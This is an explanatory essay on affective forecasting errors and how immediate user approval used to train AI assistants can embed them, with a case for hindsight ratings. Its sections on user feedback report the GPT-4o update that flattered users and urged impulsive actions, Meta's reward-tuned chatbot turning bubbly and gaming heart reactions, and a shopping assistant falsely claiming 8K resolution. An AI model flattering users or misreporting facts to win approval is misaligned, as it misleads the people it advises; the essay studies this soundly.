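# Affective forecasting errors and the case for judging AI assistants in hindsight

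## What an approval rating asks a user to predict

An affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel after an event or a choice. People make such forecasts when they choose a career, a spouse or a car. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have compared these forecasts with the feelings that followed and found errors that tend to run in a consistent direction. These errors matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate an answer before acting on it. Some researchers have proposed collecting the rating later, after the person has seen what the answer led to. Whether that would help depends first on what the early rating reflects.

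A user has a job offer in another city and asks an assistant whether to accept it. The assistant compares the salaries and rents, mentions the friends she would leave behind, and advises her to go. A minute later she presses thumbs-up. This is an immediate approval, a judgment of an answer before anyone knows its consequences. If she judged the same answer again after a year in the new city, she would be giving a hindsight rating. Both are imperfect measures of the answer's later value, which is what the help turned out to be worth to her.

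### The parts of a rating

At least three judgments can contribute to her thumbs-up. She may be rating the exchange itself, because the assistant was quick and friendly and took her worries seriously. This requires no forecast, since she already knows how the exchange felt. She may also be making a factual forecast that the advice will work, meaning that the firm is sound, the rent is what the assistant told her, and the job matches its description. And she may be making an affective forecast about how she will feel living there on an ordinary weekday, with the new salary and without her old friends.

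The two forecasts can go wrong separately. To keep them apart, write $e$ for the pleasantness of the exchange, $q(o)$ for the probability she gives to an outcome $o$ of following the advice, and $\hat{u}(o)$ for how good she expects that outcome to feel. Her immediate approval then follows something like

$$e + \sum_o q(o)\,\hat{u}(o),$$

while the later value depends on the outcome that actually occurs and, so far as feelings are what matter to her, on how it actually feels, $u(o)$. Better information about the firm improves $q$. It does nothing for $\hat{u}$. The formula is bookkeeping and not a fitted model of what users do, but it makes one gap in the existing work easy to see.

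In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit version of the idea that immediate ratings rest on forecasts. They argue that the value of an assistant's help depends on what the user later does with it, so anyone who rates the help at the end of the conversation has to predict what that will be, and the assistant's own words can sway the prediction. In one of their examples, a customer needs 8K resolution, and a shopping assistant claims that two of the three options have it when neither does. A customer who believes this will approve of the answer and later regret the purchase.

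In their mathematical model, the rater calculates expected utility from the user's true preferences and possibly false beliefs about the state of the world, so any mistake is in the beliefs, $q$. The same is true in their simulated shop, where utility depends on the item's price and whether it meets the customer's requirement. A customer there can be misinformed but cannot want the wrong thing. In an affective forecasting error, the customer does want the wrong thing. For example, she gets a screen that really has 8K resolution, but after a week she no longer notices it.

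### Decision utility, predicted utility and experienced utility

*Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) distinguished three kinds of utility, and *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) developed the definitions. Decision utility is the weight of an outcome in a decision, which observers infer from people's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure the outcome brings, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Predicted utility is a person's belief about the experienced utility of an outcome.

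Modern economists had largely dropped experienced utility for two reasons. They argued that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling, and that nobody needs to, because rational people who want to feel good will choose accordingly. Kahneman and colleagues answered the second argument with a story about a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utility, and an economist who watched only his choices would not detect the difference.

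A developer who trains an assistant on immediate approval is in roughly the same position as that economist. When the user with the job offer prefers one answer to another, she reveals the decision utility of the answers. How she imagines life in the new city is predicted utility, and how she experiences that life is experienced utility. Her preference is a good guide to that experience only to the extent that she imagines it accurately.

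Kahneman and Snell tested how accurately people predict changes in their own tastes. They asked people how their liking for plain yogurt or a short piece of music would change, and then exposed them to it daily for a week. Most often people predicted that they would like it less, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. Across individuals, there was little or no correlation between predicted and actual changes. Eating yogurt for a week is very different from pursuing a career, and tastes in the study were fairly stable overall. But the task was about as easy as predicting a feeling can be, since it involved one simple stimulus and only seven days.

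Kahneman and colleagues did not claim in *Back to Bentham?* that pleasure and pain are all that matter. Their analysis applies where a separate value judgment has made experienced utility a relevant criterion. Later value can likewise include more than feelings. The user might move to be near an ailing father, be less happy for it, and still be right to have gone.

The systematic study of these forecasts developed in social psychology. According to Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003), nearly all earlier research on prediction had examined whether people can foresee external events, such as a share price, or their own behaviour, such as a divorce. They argued that people care about such events largely as stand-ins for happiness, and that the stand-in is only as good as the person's knowledge of how happy the event will make them. Most of the early studies recorded only forecasts.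 To measure accuracy, researchers also had to record people's later feelings on the same scales.

Wilson and Gilbert divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. People usually get the valence right. In a simulated dating game, every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning a date than after losing one. Winners were in a better mood on average, though forecasters overestimated how good or bad they would feel. People usually predict the specific emotion correctly too, but not always. Women who imagined a job interviewer asking sexually harassing questions expected to feel mainly anger, whereas women who were asked those questions in what they believed was a real interview felt mainly fear.

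Predicting valence correctly is enough to rank two options when one is pleasant and the other unpleasant, but most decisions on which people want advice involve options that mix good and bad. The user knows that more money will feel good and that missing her friends will feel bad. Whether she should go depends on how good, how bad and for how long, and people forecast strength and duration poorly. Wilson and Gilbert name marriage and career among the decisions that people base at least partly on such forecasts in a short 2005 review, also titled *Affective Forecasting*.

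Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. The focusing illusion is giving too much weight to whatever one is attending to, and projection bias is expecting one's future tastes to be closer to present ones than they will be. Coleman (2022) lists six biases in *Affective forecasting*, including the belief that feelings will be less intense in the future than in the present, which seems at first to conflict with impact bias.

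### How ratings become training

Developers use ratings to change an assistant's behaviour in two steps. They first fit a model that predicts the ratings, then adjust the assistant to score well on that model.

The usual raw material is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns it into a score $r$ that can take any value, and for two answers A and B the formula becomes

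$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output one number, the score $r$, for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on many comparisons by minimizing $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. This raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as well as possible.

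Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from the theory of choice. Suppose a rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random disturbance, $r + \epsilon$, and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the formula follows exactly. A forecasting error that varies at random from one rater to the next behaves like part of $\epsilon$, making choices noisier but favouring neither answer over many comparisons. If most raters share an error, it becomes part of $r$, and the reward model scores it as quality.

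Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Zeng and colleagues note that preference data generally do not determine a unique reward function unless the score of some reference answer is fixed. If every rater overestimates the benefit of both answers by the same amount, which is a level error, the result of the comparison does not change. A ranking error differs between the answers and can put the worse one first.

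In the second step developers train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best the assistant can do is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This step can greatly enlarge a small preference in the ratings. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, a lead of one point, and the starting model gives the two equally often. With $\beta = 0.25$, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, so the trained assistant picks A over B about 98% of the time. If the 73% came from a forecast that most raters got wrong, nearly every user now receives the answer that raters preferred because of that mistake.

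### User feedback as a reward signal

The raters in this scheme are often paid annotators, but companies have also used the reactions of ordinary users. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

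Before launching the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The test users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its longer account, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight.

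The episode shows that developers can rely on immediate approval in both training and the launch decision, and that it can miss a serious fault both times. It is weaker evidence about affective forecasts, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can also give an agreeable answer a thumbs-up simply because it is pleasant to read. That pleasure is $e$ in the notation above and involves no prediction.

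Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta isolated the effect of one such signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji, a "Love Reaction", on a response. Because users react to single responses, the model estimates a probability for each one and doesn't require pairs. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight on this reward. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, with helpfulness falling more steeply at the higher weight. The tone became more positive and bubbly, and when optimized too heavily for the reward, the assistant began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

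Han and colleagues had picked the heart partly because it was associated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But an affectionate farewell cannot make advice better, so the extra hearts it received must have come from the pleasantness of the exchange.

By 2026 at least one laboratory described a different practice for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains how the company trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview to be less sycophantic about relationships. Anthropic wrote synthetic scenarios modelled on the ways users push back, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. It then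 stress-tested the new models on conversations that users had shared through the thumbs feedback buttons and in which older models had been sycophantic. This account covers one part of training, and Anthropic did not say in it whether thumbs ratings act as a reward elsewhere. Comparison-based training remains in use, and in October 2026 Zeng and colleagues still presented it as the standard method.

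Replacing the user with an AI grader keeps the user's pleasure at being agreed with out of the rating, but the grader must still predict how the advice will turn out, because it judges the advice before anyone has followed it. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts cannot show how people acted afterwards, and suggests follow-up interviews to find out.

### Which requests depend on a forecast

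How much of a rating is forecast varies a great deal with the request.

| Request | What the user can check before rating | What the user has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a software bug | Whether the program now runs | Whether the fix will hold up in later use |
| Factual answer | Sometimes a source | Whether the answer is true; seldom anything about feelings |
| Purchase | Price, and some of the specifications | Whether the item will work as described, and how much owning it will please her |
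| Advice on a relationship | Whether the advice fits her own account of events | How the other person will react, and how she will feel months or years later |

The order assumes that users check what they can. A programmer who rates the fix without running it is also forecasting, and a shopper who waits a week before rating has far less left to predict. A forecast can also be hard without being affective. A user who cannot verify a historical date is uncertain about a fact, and understanding her own psychology would not help her. Affective forecasts start to matter with the purchase and matter most in advice on how to live.

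People ask for such advice in a small but not negligible share of conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations on claude.ai from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of them, roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, career questions 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Anthropic's examples include whether to take a job and whether to move far away. OpenAI gave no figure in its account of the GPT-4o update, but said it had not seen as much use for deeply personal advice a year earlier.

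The share of ratings that involve affective forecasts could be higher or lower than 6%, because users rate some kinds of conversation more often than others. At Meta, only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the AI. On relationships, where users have to forecast a great deal, the assistant is also unusually likely to endorse the forecast they came with. Using an automatic grader, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations.

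### The argument for hindsight

The case for replacing immediate approval with hindsight ratings, so far as it rests on affective forecasting, has four premises:

1. Immediate ratings contain affective forecasts.
2. Those forecasts err systematically.
3. The errors change which answers people prefer.
4. Later ratings err less.

If all four hold, an assistant trained on immediate approval will learn to give some answers that people like at first but value less later, and training on hindsight ratings would reduce the damage.

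The premises are independent enough that the argument can fail at any of them. If the thumbs-up mostly records a pleasant exchange, users' errors about their future feelings barely affect the reward model, however large they are. Random errors average out over many comparisons, so the second premise has to say "systematically". The third premise is easy to overlook because psychologists typically report how many points people overestimate a feeling by, and an overestimate that applies equally to both answers is a level error, which doesn't change which answer the user prefers. On the fourth premise, Kahneman and colleagues also documented systematic errors in how people evaluate their past experiences, so a rating isn't accurate just because it comes later.

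If any of the four premises failed, some arguments for hindsight would still hold. The customer with the wrong screen would rate her assistant more accurately after the delivery even if she were a perfect judge of her own feelings, because her error was about a fact. The four premises would add a reason to wait even when the assistant has told the truth and the user has understood it. Each needs its own test. The second has the longest experimental record, in which Wilson and Gilbert found the impact bias to be the most prevalent error.

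## Impact bias: overestimating how strongly and how long an outcome will be felt

Researchers measure impact bias by asking for the same rating twice. Before an event such as an election, people rate how happy they expect to be some time after a particular outcome. When that time comes, the same people, or others who experienced that outcome, rate how happy they are. If the forecast is more extreme than the later report, the forecasters overestimated the impact. On a scale from 1 to 9, a voter who expects a 3 after a defeat but later reports a 5 has made this error, and so has one who expects an 8 after a victory but reports a 6.

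A single later rating often can't show whether forecasters misjudged the intensity of a feeling or its duration. Suppose a man expects losing his job to lower his mood by 4 points at first, and expects the drop to halve every four weeks. After eight weeks he should be 1 point below his usual mood, but he is only a quarter of a point below. He may have started 4 points down, as expected, and recovered twice as fast, or he may have started only 1 point down and recovered at the expected speed. Researchers can separate the two errors by taking several readings or by asking outright how long a mood will last, but in *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) could name only a handful of studies that had done either.

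### Breakups, tenure and other bad news

Much of the early evidence comes from *Immune Neglect* (1998), in which Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues ran six studies of unwelcome events: a breakup, failure to get tenure, an election defeat, an unflattering personality assessment, an account of a child's death, and a job rejection. They concluded that people overestimated how long they would feel bad about all six.

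In the romance study, students in a relationship predicted how happy they would be two months after it ended. Students whose relationships had ended were happier than this group predicted, and about as happy as the students still with their partners.

The tenure study involved people with more at stake, since an American assistant professor who is denied tenure usually has to leave the university. Assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be in the years after a decision for or against them. Gilbert and colleagues compared these forecasts with reports from former assistant professors who had already had their decision. The forecasters expected the outcome to make a large difference to their happiness over the first five years, but the difference was much smaller among the former assistant professors.

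Both studies compare different people, so differences between those people could also explain the results. A student whose relationship ended may have cared less about it than one whose relationship lasted, and so had less to get over. Later studies of elections and exams avoid this problem by following the same people from forecast to outcome.

Levine and colleagues later converted the six results into effect sizes, which express the gap between forecast and report in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size was 0.69 for the tenure study, 0.67 for the election, 0.46 for the personality assessment, 0.95 for the child's death and 1.06 for the job rejection. For the romance study it was −0.10, which would mean no overestimate at all. Their table combines the effects within each study, so this number may not describe the breakup forecasts alone.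 Still, it is a reason not to base the case on the breakup study, which is probably the best known of the six.

### Immune neglect

Gilbert and colleagues explained the error by how people come to terms with bad news. A rejected job applicant feels hurt, which prompts him to look for an explanation he can accept. He may decide that the interviewer was careless or that the commute would have been awful. As he comes to believe this, the hurt fades and he thinks about the job less. Gilbert and colleagues called these processes the psychological immune system. People mostly don't notice them, so the applicant is likely to conclude that the job never mattered much and to learn nothing about his ability to recover. When he next imagines a rejection, he expects the hurt to last because he leaves out the explaining that will follow, an omission known as immune neglect.

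Wilson and Gilbert describe the same failure as not anticipating how quickly people will make sense of what happens to them, and consider it especially strong for negative events. They give it as one of two main causes of the impact bias, along with focalism, the tendency to forget how much else will be going on.

Focalism would also produce an overestimate, so an overestimate alone cannot show which cause is at work. The job rejection study was designed to separate the causes. Participants were candidates for an attractive job. In one condition a single judge made the decision, and in the other a panel rejected a candidate only if all its members agreed. One person's opinion is easier to explain away than a unanimous panel's, so coping should work faster after rejection by the single judge. Participants predicted that they would feel equally bad in either case. They did immediately after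 the rejection, but ten minutes later those rejected by the single judge felt better than those rejected by the panel.

The two groups lost the same job, waited the same ten minutes, and had the same distractions in their lives. If people had merely forgotten about those distractions, their forecasts would have been too gloomy by about the same amount in both conditions. Instead, they failed to foresee that their recovery would depend on how easily they could excuse the result. That is fairly direct evidence for immune neglect, although it covers ten minutes in a laboratory rather than the years after a tenure decision.

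Immune neglect should bias users against advice that carries a risk of disappointment. If an assistant tells a user to apply for a post she may not get, or to have a difficult conversation with her brother, she imagines the refusal and how she will feel that evening. She is unlikely to imagine that, a month later, she will have found an adequate explanation of why it didn't work out. She may give the cautious answer a thumbs-up partly for that reason.

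### Advice that keeps options open

People's coping also depends on whether they can still change their minds, and they don't foresee this either. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied photography students who chose which of their own prints to keep. Only some could change their choice afterwards. The students expected this opportunity to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who had it liked their prints less. Gilbert and Ebert argue that being able to change a decision interferes with the rationalizing that normally makes people content with their choices, and that people still prefer decisions they can change.

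One answer advises the user with the job offer from another city to resign and go, and another advises her to take a year's leave so that she can come back. If she is like most people, she will prefer the second, partly because it feels safer. She won't consider that she would spend the year asking herself whether to go back, whereas a person who knows she is staying finds reasons to like the place.

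An assistant may still be right to advise people to keep their options open. The photography students learned nothing between choosing a print and rating it that would have given them a good reason to switch. But a new job can turn out to be badly run, and the right to return to the old one is then worth a great deal, however much unease it caused in the meantime. In the notation used earlier, flexibility helps when a bad outcome occurs, and the probability of that outcome is part of $q$. The photography result concerns only $\hat{u}$, the feeling that the person expects. It suggests that people who judge advice immediately somewhat overrate advice to stay flexible, but it does not show by how much.

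### Advice that avoids a loss

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) applied the same reasoning to money. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Because of it, many people turn down a coin toss that would win them $60 or lose them $40, even though the bet makes $10 on average. Refusing is still sensible for someone who would suffer more from losing the $40 than she would enjoy winning the $60. But Kermer and colleagues point out that if losing a dollar has no more emotional impact than winning one, refusing such a bet maximizes neither money nor happiness.

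In two studies, participants predicted how they would feel about winning and losing in a gambling task, and then gambled. They expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but the losses affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would rationalize a loss and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) review this work alongside a 2014 study by Rutledge and colleagues, and conclude from both that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse they were when they decided.

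Suppose a user asks whether to move some savings from a deposit account into shares. If the assistant recommends leaving the money where it is, she is spared the thought of a loss and will tend to approve of the answer more than her later feelings would justify. The gambling results support this only for losses that people can easily rationalize. If she would need the money for rent, losing it would have consequences that rationalizing could not remove.

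### Misjudging the feeling or misreading the question

Levine and colleagues accept that forecasts and later reports often disagree, but dispute how much of the disagreement is a mistake about feelings. In the typical study, a researcher asks people to imagine that their candidate has won and then asks, "In general, how happy will you feel?" Levine and colleagues suspected that people take this to mean how happy they will feel about the victory. Weeks later, the researcher asks how happy they are in general without mentioning the election, and by then they are thinking about other things, such as lunch or an overdue essay. If so, the researcher is recording a forecasting error when people have actually answered two different questions.

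They tested this on the 2008 American presidential election with 394 students, 238 of whom preferred Barack Obama and 156 John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, the students imagined that Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after he won, the researchers again split each group at random. Half the students rated their happiness in general, with no mention of the election, and half rated their happiness about the result.

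The wording of the first question made no difference to students' predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 out of 9 for their happiness in general and 7.50 for their happiness about the result, and McCain's predicted 3.01 and 3.06. But their accuracy depended a great deal on how the later question was worded. Students who rated their happiness in general had overestimated the result's impact, with an effect size of 0.48 for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's. Among students who rated their happiness about the result, Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, and McCain's were about as unhappy as they had predicted.

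Levine and colleagues also report that forecasts correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result, but at only 0.30 with later happiness in general. The first figure overstates how well people forecast, because it pools both candidates' supporters. Anyone could have foreseen that Obama's supporters would be pleased and McCain's would not, and that difference alone produces a high correlation.

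In a further study they asked 200 students how they had understood the question. Of the students asked about happiness in general, 75% to 81% said they had taken the question to be about the election, depending on how the options were worded. These students predicted more happiness than those who had read the question as intended, about 7.7 compared with 7.0.

The most useful experiment by Levine and colleagues used exam grades. Students predicted how they would feel in the week after getting a grade lower than they expected, which then happened to 77% of them. Among these students, those given only the usual question had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of nearly two points. Another group was first asked how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the usual question was about something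 else, their happiness in general. Their error was 0.63 points, about a third as large. So a large part of the impact bias in this study came from the procedure, and a smaller part remained when most students understood what they were predicting.

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated by 0.55 standard deviations. When researchers asked about feelings in general, the overestimate was 0.80 after a delay and 0.16 immediately, while the event was still on people's minds. When they asked about feelings about the event itself, it was 0.37 after a delay and −0.01 immediately. Of these four estimates, only the 0.80 differed reliably from zero.

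The 0.37 matters most for hindsight ratings, because a user who judges an old piece of advice is answering a specific question after a delay. It is also the least settled of the four figures. Of the seven studies behind it, five found overestimates between 0.58 and 0.80 and two found underestimates. Because the results differ so much, their average is of little use for predicting a new case.

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects, and recorded some results wrongly. They wrote that the claim was "clearly not supported" once these errors were corrected. They added that the new experiments were open to other explanations, mainly focalism. A person preoccupied with the election may read a question about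 life in general as a question about the election, and that misreading would then be a symptom of the impact bias.

The rejoinder by Levine, Lench and colleagues, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), compares the two sides' numbers. When Wilson and Gilbert removed studies with conditions meant to reduce the bias, the overestimate for specific questions after a delay rose from 0.37 to 0.53, which does differ reliably from zero. They also recoded several studies, which raised the figure for immediate specific questions from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed cases. Levine and colleagues objected that the recoding was selective. They also showed that, even with the recoding, the general question after a delay produced a larger overestimate than the immediate specific question.

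They had better evidence on focalism. Students who rated the election as more important to them were no more likely to misread the question. The two questions added in the exam study mentioned only the grade, so they could hardly have distracted anyone from it. Students who answered them also did not expect to think about their grade any less.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In the 1998 study of the child's death, people read the newspaper story, answered a few questions about how well written it was, and then reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay. Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment to test whether the questions mattered. On a 9-point scale of how bad they would feel after reading the story, forecasters predicted an average of 4.92. Readers who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, those who first answered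 the questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. So a brief distraction can turn a roughly correct forecast into a large overestimate. The gap between forecasts and immediate ratings was not statistically significant, but with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness later. They disagree about the size of that error and about whether people also misjudge how strongly they will feel when they are thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues have the stronger case on the first point, because the error shrank by two thirds when they changed only the questions. The second point is still open for long delays, since their experiments followed people for a week at most.

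The dispute barely affects the photography study, because Gilbert and Ebert asked how much students liked a particular print, which nobody could mistake for a question about life in general. It matters more for the two gambling studies. Levine and colleagues classed both as using a general question after a delay, so losses might still hurt more than gains whenever people think about them. In the job rejection study, a misread question might help explain why people failed to predict that one group would recover faster than the other. The two groups did feel equally bad at the moment of rejection, and people may have thought they were predicting that moment. A misread question cannot explain why one group actually recovered faster.

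### Intensity, frequency and mood

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, replaced the single impact bias with three forecasts that can be right or wrong separately. People predict how intensely they will feel about an event when they think of it, how frequently they will have that feeling in a day, and how the event will affect their overall mood. The researchers expected people to predict intensity best, because people focus on the event both when they forecast the feeling and when they later think about the event. Frequency depends on what else comes up, and mood depends on how well the person has adapted, and people foresee neither very well.

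The researchers posted their hypotheses before collecting data and tested them on 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans who had a clear preference in the 2016 presidential election. The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the later report. People tend to misread the "General feeling" question.

| Forecast | Exam grade, two days later | Election, same week | Election, three weeks later |
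|---|---|---|---|
| General feeling | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| Intensity | 0.36 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Frequency | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Effect on mood | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.76 |

The ratings ran from 1 to 9, except in the election study, which used an 11-point scale for frequency and mood. Converting those figures to the 9-point scale would reduce them by a fifth without changing the pattern.

People predicted the intensity of their feelings about the election almost perfectly and slightly overestimated it for the exam. In every case, they overestimated the frequency of their feelings by more than a point. This error cannot come from confusing the event with life in general, because the question named the event both times. The mood error doubled between the first week and the third. Lench and colleagues had predicted this growth, reasoning that people keep adapting after an event and don't expect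 to. Immune neglect would also lead to this growth.

Three further laboratory experiments examined the causes. People mispredicted how intensely they would feel when the event came to seem more or less important than they had expected, and how often they would feel it when they thought about the event more or less often than expected. An assistant that describes a new job as life-changing may therefore distort a user's intensity forecast, and a user who doesn't foresee how busy she will be distorts her own frequency forecast.

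Lench and colleagues cite similar findings from 2016 studies by Doré and colleagues and by Kaplan and colleagues. People in those studies predicted the intensity of their response to an event far better than their general emotion or mood. There are exceptions in both directions. Widows and widowers, for example, underestimate how intense their grief will be around the anniversary of the death.

All these figures are group averages, and a group's average forecast can be accurate even when its members' forecasts are wrong. In a meta-analysis of 16 studies, Mathieu and Gosling (2012) tested whether the people who expect to feel best are the ones who later do, and found a mean correlation of 0.28. Even if the average forecast were unbiased, a developer could learn rather little from individual forecasts about who will be pleased.

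### Two questions about the same advice

The exam study gives a small example of how a hindsight rating can depend on the question asked. In the group that answered the added questions, 68 students got a lower grade than they had expected. A few days later, they rated their happiness about the grade at 4.04 and their happiness in general at 6.03. They had predicted 4.34 and 5.40, so their forecast was accurate for happiness about the grade but too gloomy for happiness in general.

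A user's forecast can likewise be right about how she will feel about an outcome but wrong about how happy she will be in general. Suppose the woman with the job offer moved because she expected the higher salary to make her happy, and the assistant encouraged her. A year later the company asks, "How good was this advice?" The question reminds her of the move and the salary, which please her as much as she had expected, so she rates the advice highly. Had the company asked, "How is your life going?", she might have given the same answer as before she moved, because on most days she doesn't think about her salary. Nobody in these studies rated advice, so this is an inference from how people rate feelings. If it holds, answers to a hindsight question that names the advice will tend to confirm the forecast behind the original thumbs-up, except where the facts turned out differently.

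Which question comes closer to later value depends on the decision. Levine and colleagues defend the specific question with the example of parents who have lost a child. Years later, the parents' general mood may have recovered, and they may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think of the death. That recovery would not be a reason to stop keeping their other children out of traffic. For choices about safety or loyalty, how strongly a person feels when she considers the outcome may be the right guide. For a job or a flat, which is part of her ordinary days, how often she is glad of it seems more important.

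The general question also has a practical weakness, because so much besides the advice affects a person's reply that a developer could learn almost nothing about the advice from one reply. The developer would have to compare large numbers of users who had received different answers to similar questions.

A frequency question like the one Lench and colleagues used would fall in between. They asked people how often, on the previous day, they had felt happy or unhappy about their grade. A company could ask the woman how often in the past week she had felt glad or sorry that she moved. Her answer would still be tied to the advice, and it would cover the part of the forecast that people got wrong in both of Lench and colleagues' field studies.

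## Focusing illusion: overweighting whatever is in view

People may overestimate how often an event will make them glad or sorry because they overestimate how often they will think about it. They give the event their full attention while making the forecast, but afterwards they also have work, meals and other things to think about. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) called this error a focusing illusion.

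The error is a difference between two sets of weights. Suppose an outcome $o$ has features such as salary, climate and friends, and let $v_k(o)$ be how good or bad feature $k$ feels while the person has it in mind. Let $a_k$ be the share of her attention that the feature gets when she makes the forecast, and $w_k$ the share it gets on an ordinary day once she is living with the outcome. Her forecast and her experience are then roughly

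$$\hat{u}(o) = \sum_k a_k\,v_k(o), \qquad u(o) = \sum_k w_k\,v_k(o),$$

and the forecast is off by $\sum_k (a_k - w_k)\,v_k(o)$. She can be right about every $v_k$ and still get the total wrong.

We can put invented numbers on the example of the woman with the job offer. Compared with staying, the new salary adds 4 points to her experience whenever she thinks about it, and the absence of her friends subtracts 3. While deciding, she gives 60% of her attention to the salary and 40% to her friends, so she expects a gain of 1.2 points. In the new city, she gives 5% of her attention to the salary and 20% to her absent friends. The rest goes to things that would have been much the same in either place. Her experience is then 0.4 points worse than if she had stayed. The expected gain became a loss because her attention to the salary fell more than her attention to her friends.

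This simplifies a theory that psychologists have mostly stated in words. It also assumes that a feature affects feelings only while a person attends to it, which is not always true.

### California and the Midwest

Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 undergraduates at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own lives, and others rated the life of a student "with your values and interests" at one of the other three universities. Everyone rated satisfaction with life overall, and then with eleven aspects of it, from −5 to +5. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, adjusted for demographic differences between the regions.

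| Satisfaction with | Students rating themselves | Midwesterners' prediction | Californians' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate overall | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. They were roughly right that Californians liked their climate much more, but they wrongly expected this to make a noticeable difference to overall life satisfaction. If the entire predicted gap came from the climate, the Midwesterners gave it a weight of about 0.18 (0.57 divided by 3.12). The same calculation using students' ratings of their own lives gives a weight of almost zero.

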